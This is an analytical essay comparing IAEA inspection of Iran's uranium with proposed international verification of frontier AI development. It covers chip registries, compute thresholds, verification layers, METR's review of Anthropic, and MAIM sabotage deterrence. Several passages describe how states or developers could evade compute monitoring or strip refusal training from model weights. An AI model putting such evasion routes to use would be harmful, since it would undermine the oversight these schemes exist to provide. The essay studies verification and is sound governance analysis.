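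Four Western governments sponsored the Board's main resolutions, and Russia and China voted against them. Press TV's *New resolution and UNSC referral show IAEA continues to be weaponized* (2026) accused Western powers of using nuclear oversight to put pressure on Iran. The vote counts give some support to the idea that politics matters. Thirty governments backed the censure of June 2022, but only 19 backed the finding of June 2025, although the agency's case had become more detailed. The Board's membership changes from year to year, and governments changed their minds about what a resolution would achieve, for reasons unrelated to the uranium particles. Still, the alliances behind a vote do not show that the finding was wrong, and Iran had not explained the particles to the Board before either vote.

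Israeli leaders did not help the agency's reputation by celebrating the 2022 vote. Naftali Bennett, then prime minister, said it showed a "distinction between good and evil", according to Dawn. The resolution itself was a complaint about insufficient cooperation. Grossi had angered Iran by visiting Israel shortly before the vote, though he also went to Tehran several times.

Part of the monitoring depends on voluntary contributions, which could give donors influence. In May 2025 the agency estimated that they covered €4.6 million, or 44 percent, of the yearly cost of its work under the deal and the Additional Protocol. Their share of all its safeguards work in Iran was smaller, at about 16 percent, based on figures that Iran's mission took from the agency's report for 2024 (€4.3 million, alongside €22.6 million from the regular budget). All members pay into the regular budget, and in June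 2026 one Board member could not vote because it was behind on its dues. Weighing uranium at declared plants is ordinary safeguards work, so a donor who stopped paying would have had little influence over the stockpile figure. Donors had more influence over the extra monitoring under the deal, most of which Iran had already ended.

Iran's broadest objection is that inspectors count its uranium to a tenth of a kilogram while Israel, which most experts believe has nuclear weapons, accepts no such inspection. The agency cannot remedy this while Israel stays outside the NPT. The objection does not make the figures on Iran any less accurate. But because Iran joined the treaty and opened its plants, Israel could tie a public threat to Iran's inventory, while Iran had no official count of Israel's to use in the same way.

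### What the parties actually disputed

Iran rarely disputed the uranium weights the IAEA reported. In June 2025 its mission wrote in Iran's defence that the enrichment and stockpile of 60 percent uranium were "fully under the Agency's monitoring and verification". Netanyahu used the same stockpile to justify the war.

The main exception concerned much older material. In March 2022, Iran was dissolving natural uranium at Isfahan that came from the Tehran laboratory where it had once made uranium metal. Inspectors checked the amount and found that it did not match the 302.7 kg Iran had declared. Iran corrected its accounts in February 2024, which settled the difference at Isfahan but implied that the laboratory's waste had contained less uranium than Iran declared in 2003 and 2004. That May the agency told Iran that more of the laboratory's uranium was missing than measurement errors could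 explain, and by September it had raised its estimate of the missing amount. Iran replied that the calculation was "not correct". Readers can recalculate the balance of 60 percent uranium from the quarterly reports, but they cannot easily settle a dispute over laboratory experiments from the 1990s.

Iran objected more often to how Director General Grossi and the Board interpreted the figures than to the figures themselves. Its mission accepted that Iran was enriching to 60 percent but said that Grossi had no right to call a lawful activity a "serious concern". It also accused him of exaggerating in interviews, where he did sometimes go further than the quarterly reports. According to Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026), he said that the 440.9 kg could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but added that this did not mean Iran had one.

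Such remarks carry more weight when there is no recent measurement. The agency's reports in 2026 gave no current size or location for the stockpile, yet The Jerusalem Post reported in September that the agency believed more than 200 kg remained at one site. That may well be a good estimate, but inspectors had not weighed the material, and Iran could dismiss the estimate as opinion, which it had never done with the May 2025 figures.

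By November 2026 the argument had moved to who was to blame for the missing figures. Murphy reported that the four Western governments told the Board it was "up to Iran" to let the inspectors return. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reported that Najafi, Iran's ambassador, said holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim.

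## What could an independent body measure in AI development?

Israel and Iran could quote the same stockpile figure because inspectors had weighed the uranium. Similar checks on artificial intelligence (AI) would first need something inspectors can measure. Developers train an AI model by having thousands of specialised chips process enormous amounts of text and other data for weeks or months. Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Researchers call the computing power used in training "compute" and count it in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication.

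Uranium was well suited to inspection. Inspectors could weigh, sample and seal it because it is a physical substance. Its mass is conserved, so whatever leaves one cylinder must turn up in another, in the waste or in the records as a loss. Physics determines how much more enrichment a given batch needs to reach weapons grade. Iran's 1974 agreement also gave inspectors a legal right to enter the declared plants.

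No treaty gives anyone a right of entry over AI. The table compares five things an inspectorate might measure on the other points.

| Quantity | Physical? | Does it balance? | Fixed distance from danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes | Yes, if someone records them at the factory | No, the same chips achieve more as software improves |
| Data-centre power | Yes | Roughly | No, and power does not show what the chips are doing |
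| Training compute | Only while the chips run | Yes, in chip-hours | No, the amount needed keeps falling |
| Scores on tests | No | No | Closer, but only for dangers that someone tests for |
| AI's share of AI research | No | No | Nobody knows |

### Chips and electricity

Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium in AI development, partly because so few companies can make the advanced ones. Belfield (2024) reports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the items that nuclear exporters control, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. An inspectorate could therefore give each chip an identity number, record every sale and check at random that the chips are where their owners say.

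Chips, however, are comparable to centrifuges rather than uranium, so counting them shows how much computing a country could do but not what it has done. The IAEA could never rebuild its count of Iran's centrifuges after 2021, and an AI inspectorate would start with a similar gap because nobody has registered the chips already in use.

That gap would shrink faster than Iran's. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard by the research group Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If that rate held for two years, the world's total would grow 6.25-fold, and the chips sold before the registry opened would make up only 16 percent of it. There could still be enough of them to matter. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's chips under false shipping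 papers in 2024 and 2025.

Large numbers of chips need a great deal of electricity, which makes the biggest sites hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates their capacity from public material such as satellite images and building permits. It puts the largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. The largest sites now draw close to a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and take about two years to build, so outsiders learn of new capacity well in advance. Epoch AI already expects a Meta site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

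*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that power use alone does not distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and that nobody has published an error rate for detecting training this way. Software that also looks at network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy when operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who did not. Inspectors at Fordow had a simpler task, because a cylinder of gas enriched to 60 percent gives the same reading even if its owner wants to mislead them.

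### Tests and surveys

Governments worry about what a model can do, and tests measure that more directly than a chip count does. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates the most advanced models, measures ability as a length of time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives models the same tasks, and finds the task length at which a model's success rate is 50%. METR warns in the title of one report that the abilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure".

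The public can understand a task length in hours, but it does not show how far a model is from causing a particular harm, because nobody knows how many hours of skilled work a dangerous act takes. Testers can also look only for dangers that someone has thought of. A developer has to train a model before anyone can test it, and by then a thief could copy the weights. Inspectors would find a stolen cylinder of uranium missing, but copying a model leaves the original in place.

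The share of AI research done by AI may matter most, because a laboratory whose models speed up its own work could outpace every other forecast. It is also the hardest to measure. Anthropic surveyed its staff about how they used its Claude models. When METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, it thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, among other things, and its own earlier research had found that people answer such questions unreliably.

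### What two years do to a limit on compute

Governments that have set numerical thresholds for AI risk have mostly based them on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order also based reporting requirements on compute, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) defend the use of compute, arguing that it is an objective number, that regulators can act on it before a dangerous ability appears, and that tests cannot account for unknown risks.

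The weakness of a compute limit is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same capabilities with less computation. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes these gains to better algorithms, data and training techniques. If a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations because governments thought a model of that size was dangerous, developers might be able to train an equally capable model two years later without exceeding the limit.

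A study of more than 200 language models, described by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of eight in two years. If a treaty capped training at 10²⁶ operations, a developer could two years later train the kind of model it was meant to prevent with about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, while staying within the limit.

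Other published rates give larger reductions.

| Rate of progress | Reduction after two years | Compute that matches the original 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 8 months | 8-fold | 1.25 × 10²⁵ |
| 3-fold a year | 9-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 4-fold a year | 16-fold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 16-fold a year | 256-fold | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| 60-fold a year | 3,600-fold | 2.8 × 10²² |

The 3-fold rate comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), whose paper *The Price of Progress* is based on the falling price of running models, not training them. The 4-fold rate is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites alongside the first two as evidence that independent estimates nearly agree. The last two rows are the ends of a range in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute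 (MIRI). MIRI favours an international halt to advanced AI development, so it has a reason to stress how fast limits go out of date. But it also used a different method. It looked at models from 2023 to 2025, counted improvements made after the main training run, and tracked the cheapest model to reach each level that others had already reached. A treaty limit would have to deal with this kind of catching up, so the higher estimates deserve some weight even if 60-fold proves too high.

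The amount of uranium needed for one bomb, about 42 kg enriched to 60 percent, does not change in this way. If it had fallen 8-fold in two years, it would have been 5.25 kg, and the 408.6 kg that Iran held in May 2025 would have counted as 77 bombs instead of nine. Analysts disagreed about how much a bomb needs, with figures from about 15 to 49 kg, but the highest figure is only a little more than three times the lowest, and a reader who preferred one assumption in 2013 could keep it in 2025. The AI estimates in the table differ by a factor of 450 after only two years.

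Regulators also disagree about which way a threshold should move. Belfield expects the usual 10²⁶ threshold to rise over time so that it catches only the few largest systems, and Ansari reports a recommendation to raise the European one to 10²⁶. A government needs a rising threshold to watch the leading developers, whose compute use has grown about 5-fold a year, but a falling one to prevent anyone from obtaining a particular capability. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the limit, using broad capability tests to decide by how much. They had rejected those tests as the main trigger, but here the tests would only have to compare models with each other, which is easier.

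A limit on compute also has an equivalent of breakout time. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and training usually gets perhaps a third of that. At that rate, a site the size of Colossus 2 could do 10²⁶ operations in about 56 hours, and an eighth of that number in seven hours. Real runs would not match this estimate exactly, but no quarterly report could catch one of that size in progress. Inspectors would have to know beforehand what the chips were going to do, or monitor them during the run.

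### How inspectors might check a declaration

Proposals for verifying AI agreements separate checking that a declaration is correct from checking that it is complete, much as the IAEA does. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) first ask whether a state has accurately described the uses of compute it declares, and then whether it has left any out. The paper, mostly by researchers at the RAND Corporation, covers only activity that uses thousands of chips for months. It proposes six "layers" of verification, each meant to be able to expose a violation on its own.

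| Layer | What it could detect | Access it needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips running a program, model or data other than the declared one | Influence over chip design, and perhaps replacement of older chips | Unsolved technical problems; suppliers that one side distrusts |
| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Devices in the data centre that both sides have vetted | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
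| Sensors such as power meters | More computing than the declared jobs explain | Sensors on site, and a trusted computer to re-run samples of the work | Nobody can yet model the expected readings well enough |
| Whistleblowers | Any breach that staff know about | A protected way for staff to report | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict each other | Permission to question employees | Some people lie well |
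| National intelligence | Any breach, including hidden data centres | None from the state under suspicion | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

The methods in the last three rows need little new technology, and Baker and colleagues think these could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. The researchers expect that a determined state could get around the first three until engineers make substantial progress. So in the near term an AI agreement would rely on informants and spies, as governments had to for information about secret sites in Iran once the IAEA could no longer monitor the country's centrifuge workshops.

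*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", the closest parallel to the IAEA's bookkeeping. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done. Inspectors check the register, partly by repeating samples of the work on a computer that both sides trust, and then see whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden training run.

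A worked example shows how precise the accounting would have to be. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 100,000 × 24 × 90 = 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors can confirm 95 percent of them, 10.8 million remain unconfirmed. Running at a third of their top speed, the chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in those hours, which is above the European threshold. At the slowest rate of progress in the earlier table, that would also be enough to match what took 10²⁶ operations two years before. Five percent of Iran's 440.9 kg would have been 22 kg, about half of what one bomb needs. Inspectors had verified all but 2 percent of that stock.

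Scher and Thiergart also look for methods that need less trust. Inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. New chips could report their rough location based on how quickly they respond to distant servers. Connections between groups of chips could also be limited. For example, a group of 128 could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside, enough to send out a model's answers but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a larger training run. Inspectors would need to see the cabling but not the company's code.

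For tests of finished models, Scher and Thiergart suggest running the evaluation in a sealed part of the chip, so that the tester cannot copy the model and the developer cannot swap it for another. They warn that most of their methods need years of research, and that even if the security works, the science of evaluation is too young to settle many important questions. They are still hopeful, because physical access can often replace missing technology. Iran's record supports this, since the IAEA's counts relied largely on scales, seals and regular visits, but it also suggests that access is the first thing a government withdraws in a dispute.

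Ansari looks at the hardware in more detail, rating 20 mechanisms from already usable to speculative. Cloud companies' billing records and coarse power monitoring are available today. The nearest equivalent to weighing a uranium cylinder would be a meter inside each chip that counts operations, but nobody has a working prototype. One design would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, or half a percent, so the chip has room for them. According to an estimate that Ansari cites, leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such features and another four years to get them into enough chips, or five and a half to eight years in total. If compute requirements kept halving every eight months, they would fall about 300-fold in five and a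 half years.

The same paper argues that such hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. The IAEA's seals work the same way.

Belfield describes an International AI Agency that might run all this. It would begin with joint testing among friendly governments, then monitor whether countries apply agreed safeguards, and only in its last phase try out audits and inspections of data centres. Countries would have a reason to join because a Secure Chips Agreement would stop those outside the system from importing the best chips. This resembles the NPT, under which states accept inspection and get help with civilian nuclear power. The incentive would be weaker for a country that made its own advanced chips. Belfield thinks the process may take years or decades, and concedes that the plan loses much of its appeal if better algorithms or training across many sites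 reduce the need for large concentrations of chips.

Gomes, who also wants an institution with a role like the IAEA's, raises a related problem. Companies already publish the weights of many capable models, and users can adapt them on ordinary computers with very little compute. Chip inspectors would not see this, whereas producing more enriched uranium always requires centrifuges.

Baker and colleagues also borrow from nuclear inspection the idea that refusing to cooperate can itself count as a breach. The Board's 2025 finding against Iran worked this way. Such a rule would help an AI agency where its instruments were weak, but states would first have to sign an agreement.

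### Who measures now

Epoch AI and METR already publish figures that governments and journalists use, though neither has any legal right of access. Epoch AI makes its estimates from outside without needing the owner's permission, so its method can in principle cover Chinese data centres as well as American ones. METR needs companies' consent for its inside assessments. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in assessing risk, all of them American or American-owned. Two rival states could not use these assessments to judge each other, just as Iran could not learn Israel's nuclear inventory from an IAEA report.

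METR carried out the fullest assessment so far at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

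METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Its main estimate, based on an index of many tests, was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. By comparison, the doubtful entries in the IAEA's May 2025 figure for uranium enriched to 60 percent came to about 3 percent of the total.

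The qualifications soon disappeared, as they had with Iran's nine bombs. The opening of an Associated Press story, published by Scripps News as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), said that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted the words "well-specified tasks".

Readers also could not repeat the calculation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and used that right on most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described its cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made cuts and describe in general terms what was missing.

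Anthropic's reason is plausible. Evidence of how a laboratory speeds up its research might help a competitor do the same, whereas nobody can learn to enrich uranium from the weight of a cylinder. An AI inspectorate would meet this problem more often than the IAEA did, and would probably have to publish its conclusions but withhold much of the evidence. Iran had a power that Anthropic lacked, since it could shut inspectors out of plants they had a legal right to enter, but it could not remove a number from the Director General's report.

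Redactions matter most when a figure lies close to a threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two but called it plausible that the true figure was higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but called it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. When Yadlin and Netanyahu disagreed in 2013 about whether Iran had reached 250 kg, outsiders could look up the separate figures for gas and powder and decide for themselves, whereas here they have to trust METR or Anthropic.

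METR also has no fixed timetable. METR's *Updates* lists reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in May, October and November 2026, pre-release tests of an OpenAI model in June and an Anthropic model in September, and a three-week attempt in October to find weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own models. Each covers a different question, so readers can't measure the change from one to the next, as they did with Iran's stockpile. *Updates* also records that attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a body that holds several laboratories' secrets would be an obvious target, as the IAEA was when Iran obtained its documents.

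### Official auditors

The newest government step is a set of deadlines for SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor, set up an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, when each company also aims to have an independent board committee review compliance.

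Auditors have no deadline, and the published commitments don't include releasing their findings. Each company will also hire its own auditor, whereas Iran could reject inspectors the IAEA proposed, as it did in 2023, but could not appoint them or pay them directly.

Access for government officials is also voluntary. A June 2026 US order lets developers give national security agencies early access, within a 30-day window, to the models most capable of cyberattacks. It gives the agencies no power to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Neither measure puts government evaluators inside a laboratory. METR was able to spend eleven weeks at Anthropic because the company agreed to it.

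## Would such a body make threats over AI more credible or more dangerous?

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed that the leading powers should threaten one another's AI projects, much as Israel threatened Iran's uranium plants. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

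An independent body that measured AI development would make threats over AI easier to believe, but it would also make an attack easier to justify. Which effect mattered more would depend on how fast the body could report and what governments threatened to do about its figures.

### From spying to open attack

The argument starts from superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone possessed it might invent weapons that defeated its rivals' nuclear forces, and a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Either way its rivals' survival would be at stake, so the three authors expect those rivals to act before the project is finished. The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI without human researchers.

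Under MAIM, states would begin by spying on each other's AI projects. If they saw a dangerous one, they could secretly degrade its training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on it, then strike its data centres, and finally widen the conflict to targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. The name recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, but under that doctrine states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to stop a project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear programme, which makes Iran's record a fair test of the idea.

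Inspections come later in the plan. The original paper argues that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, so that they don't have to decide whether to attack based on espionage alone. Hendrycks and Khoja mention chip location checks and AI-assisted inspections of data centres, and hope that deterrence will develop into international verification.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds a circular problem with threats over AI, because a state needs inspections to know whether a rival has crossed its red line but can get them only by making a believable threat about a line it cannot yet monitor. Israel never had this problem, because Iran had accepted inspectors in 1974, decades before Netanyahu drew his line. A government that wants a yardstick for AI would probably have to negotiate access before it could rely on threats.

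Better measurement would not make every part of the threat believable. MIRI lists seven conditions for deterrence, and an inspectorate would mainly help with one of them, monitoring the line. It would still be unclear whether sabotage works. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the exercises that MIRI's analyst had seen, American and Chinese players sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides continued at a slower pace. Mazarr, of RAND, thinks the threat itself is not credible, and writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

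### Would good figures prevent false alarms?

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how MAIM could start a war by mistake if American analysts saw China stockpiling advanced chips and concluded that it was racing ahead, when it was actually preparing a national cloud-computing service. An inspector who could see what the chips were doing might prevent such a war. The body would also protect a state that was keeping to the limit, since its rivals could check their worst guesses against the body's figures.

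Hendrycks and Khoja argue that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They do not think a red line has to be exact. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat. But inspections would let governments agree on earlier and more precise limits than they could enforce by spying.

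This is the best argument for measuring, and it is strongest for large, declared data centres. It weakens when the fear is of something hidden. In 2025 the IAEA could vouch for Iran's declared uranium but could not rule out a secret plant. Even a declared AI system is hard to vouch for. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might show that it would not use advanced AI to overpower its rivals. It notes that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes the model refuse certain requests. An inspector could therefore find a model harmless, and its owner could make it harmful soon afterwards.

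### Would an agreement work better than a threat?

Barnett and Scher (2025), of MIRI, would use the same instruments for another purpose. Their paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, calls on governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, and then to use it. They rate the risk of war as low under this plan and high in a world where states deter each other by sabotage. In that world, laboratories would also need security strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them.

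An agreement would have to cover more than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that progress in data and algorithms would continue if governments limited only compute, and considers how inspectors could check limits on research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect better algorithms and hardware to weaken any deterrence that depends on large data centres. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) They still see deterrence as a somewhat useful way to gain time, but their main hope is an agreement whose penalties would be worse than complying.

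In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much monitoring such an agreement would need. In the model, a leading country and a follower both pause, and either may secretly resume. Each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and an unanswered secret advance at 3.2. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts research and both get 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches 32 percent, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Inspectors can deter a breach without being sure to find it, though at that detection rate a country that cheats anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

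In this model, if one of two countries that had paused their AI research broke the agreement, the other would resume its own research rather than attack. Israel could not have responded to Iran's enrichment this way, because it had no agreed pause of its own to end.

The agreement weakens over time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, but one that cheats after a year needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Inspectors then have to work harder to catch cheating in time, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the deal. On Gan's numbers, cooperation stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement not worthwhile from the start. The payoffs are illustrative, so these figures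 are not forecasts, but the mechanism does not depend on the exact values.

*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes combining the two approaches in an international organisation that controls compute and is backed by a new system of deterrence among its members.

### Would the figures supply pretexts and targets?

Gan's model includes the resources that monitoring takes, but not the risk it poses to the monitored state's security. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that arms control is rare because the openness that proves a state is complying can also make it less secure. An inspector's notes on how a laboratory trains its models would help a rival train its own. According to the AI Frontiers essay, spying to monitor a project is hard to tell from spying to copy it.

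The notes would also help a rival plan an attack. The largest data centres are already easy to find, but inspectors would learn which building held the training run that mattered. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state that wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced system in a particular data centre and fires missiles at it. Better information would make that mistake less likely, but it would also make a deliberate strike more accurate.

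Accurate reports from the inspectorate could make war more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They think war would be more likely if it were evident that the rival's AIs were rapidly improving themselves, which is the kind of activity the inspectorate would be responsible for revealing.

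Two RAND proposals try to remove the temptation to strike. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States to conceal, disperse and harden its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of limits on progress. Dispersal would make a surprise attack less attractive but an inspector's work much harder, so a government would have to decide whether it trusted dispersal or inspection more.

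### Is there anything to draw a line on?

Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and expect rival governments to reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts that great powers would recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrived. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* denies that a discrete threshold exists. It argues that the gap between rivals is what counts, so China would have little to fear from American superintelligence if its own systems were always nearly as good. If that is right, a report on one country's level would reveal little about the danger until someone compared it with the other's, whereas Iran's 408.6 kg needed no such comparison.

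Approaching the line gradually causes another problem, which MIRI calls "salami slicing". If AI takes over AI research a little at a time, no single step seems to justify an attack. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

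These objections are convincing against a line drawn at superintelligence but weaker against one drawn well before it. Netanyahu's line of 250 kg of gas fell short of a bomb, but inspectors could weigh the gas while there was still time to act. MIRI recommends the equivalent for AI, with limits on making advanced chips or gathering them in data centres. Such limits would also stop a good deal of harmless work, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had hoped to keep the benefits of ordinary AI progress.

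### How far do the Iranian lessons carry over?

Israel's red line moved even though IAEA reports gave everyone the same figures to measure it by. The limit went from 20 percent enriched uranium to enrichment above 60 percent by 2023. An AI limit would move more often and for better reasons, because a fixed limit on compute allows more capable systems as algorithms improve. Outsiders would struggle to tell a technical update from a retreat. Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to keep clarifying their lines through dialogue, but private dialogue would leave the public as unsure of the limit as it was in 2023, when two Israeli officials gave different versions. Governments could instead publish the formula for revising the limit before they needed it.

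**The inspected state controlled access.** Iran lost no insight into Israel's programme by shutting inspectors out, because it had never had any. If two AI powers were under the same inspectorate, each would lose sight of the other's programme by doing the same, so both would have a reason to keep the arrangement going. The leader would have less reason than the follower. In Gan's calibration the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's advances, so the leader has more secrets to protect and the follower has more to learn. Private companies also own most of the AI sites, and a government might not be able to promise their cooperation for long.

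**A legal finding served as justification.** No treaty limits AI development, so no board could find a state in breach of one, but a report that a state had refused to cooperate could still help justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and they expect governments to find sabotage easier to defend as this view spreads. If a rival protected its projects and refused demands for transparency, they say, others would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". The Board's finding of June 2025 also rested on a failure to cooperate, and Israel cited it to defend an attack on a different part of the programme. The larger difference from Iran's case is that an AI rival may have nuclear weapons. A good pretext would not make war with such a rival less dangerous, though it might make covert sabotage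 more acceptable.

**Attacks can make a programme harder to inspect.** After the attacks of June 2025, nobody outside Iran could say where the uranium was. A model could be even harder to account for after an attack on a data centre, because copies might survive elsewhere and inspectors could not weigh what was missing. After the smaller attack at Karaj in 2021, the IAEA lost part of its centrifuge record and Iran became suspicious of the agency's cameras. Likewise, after a cyberattack, a data-centre operator would suspect any monitoring device that outsiders had installed. MAIM's early steps could therefore destroy the trust that its inspections would need. Hendrycks and Khoja cite Iran in support of MAIM, but on this point the comparison counts against their argument.

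### A report that arrives too late

Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium grew by almost half in its fastest quarter before the war. The effective compute used to train AI can grow faster. Training compute grows 5-fold a year, and efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year because the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. Together they increase effective compute 14-fold a year, or 1.94-fold a quarter.

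Two powers could agree on a limit in those terms, with an inspectorate that reports every quarter. Each report would come two weeks after the inspectorate closed its accounts, the same delay as in the IAEA's May 2025 report.

- On 31 March one country's largest project stands at 60 percent of the limit. The report of 14 April says so, and nobody is alarmed.
- At the usual rate the project passes the limit on about 9 June.
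- The inspectors close their next accounts on 30 June, when the project is 16 percent over.
- Their report appears on 14 July, five weeks after the crossing. By then the project is nearly 30 percent over.

A safety margin would solve this if projects grew steadily. A project can slightly more than double between one set of accounts and publication of the next, so governments could set a warning line at about 46 percent of the level they feared. A report would then show a project over the warning line before it reached the feared level. But developers train models in separate runs, and one large site could pass a limit within days.

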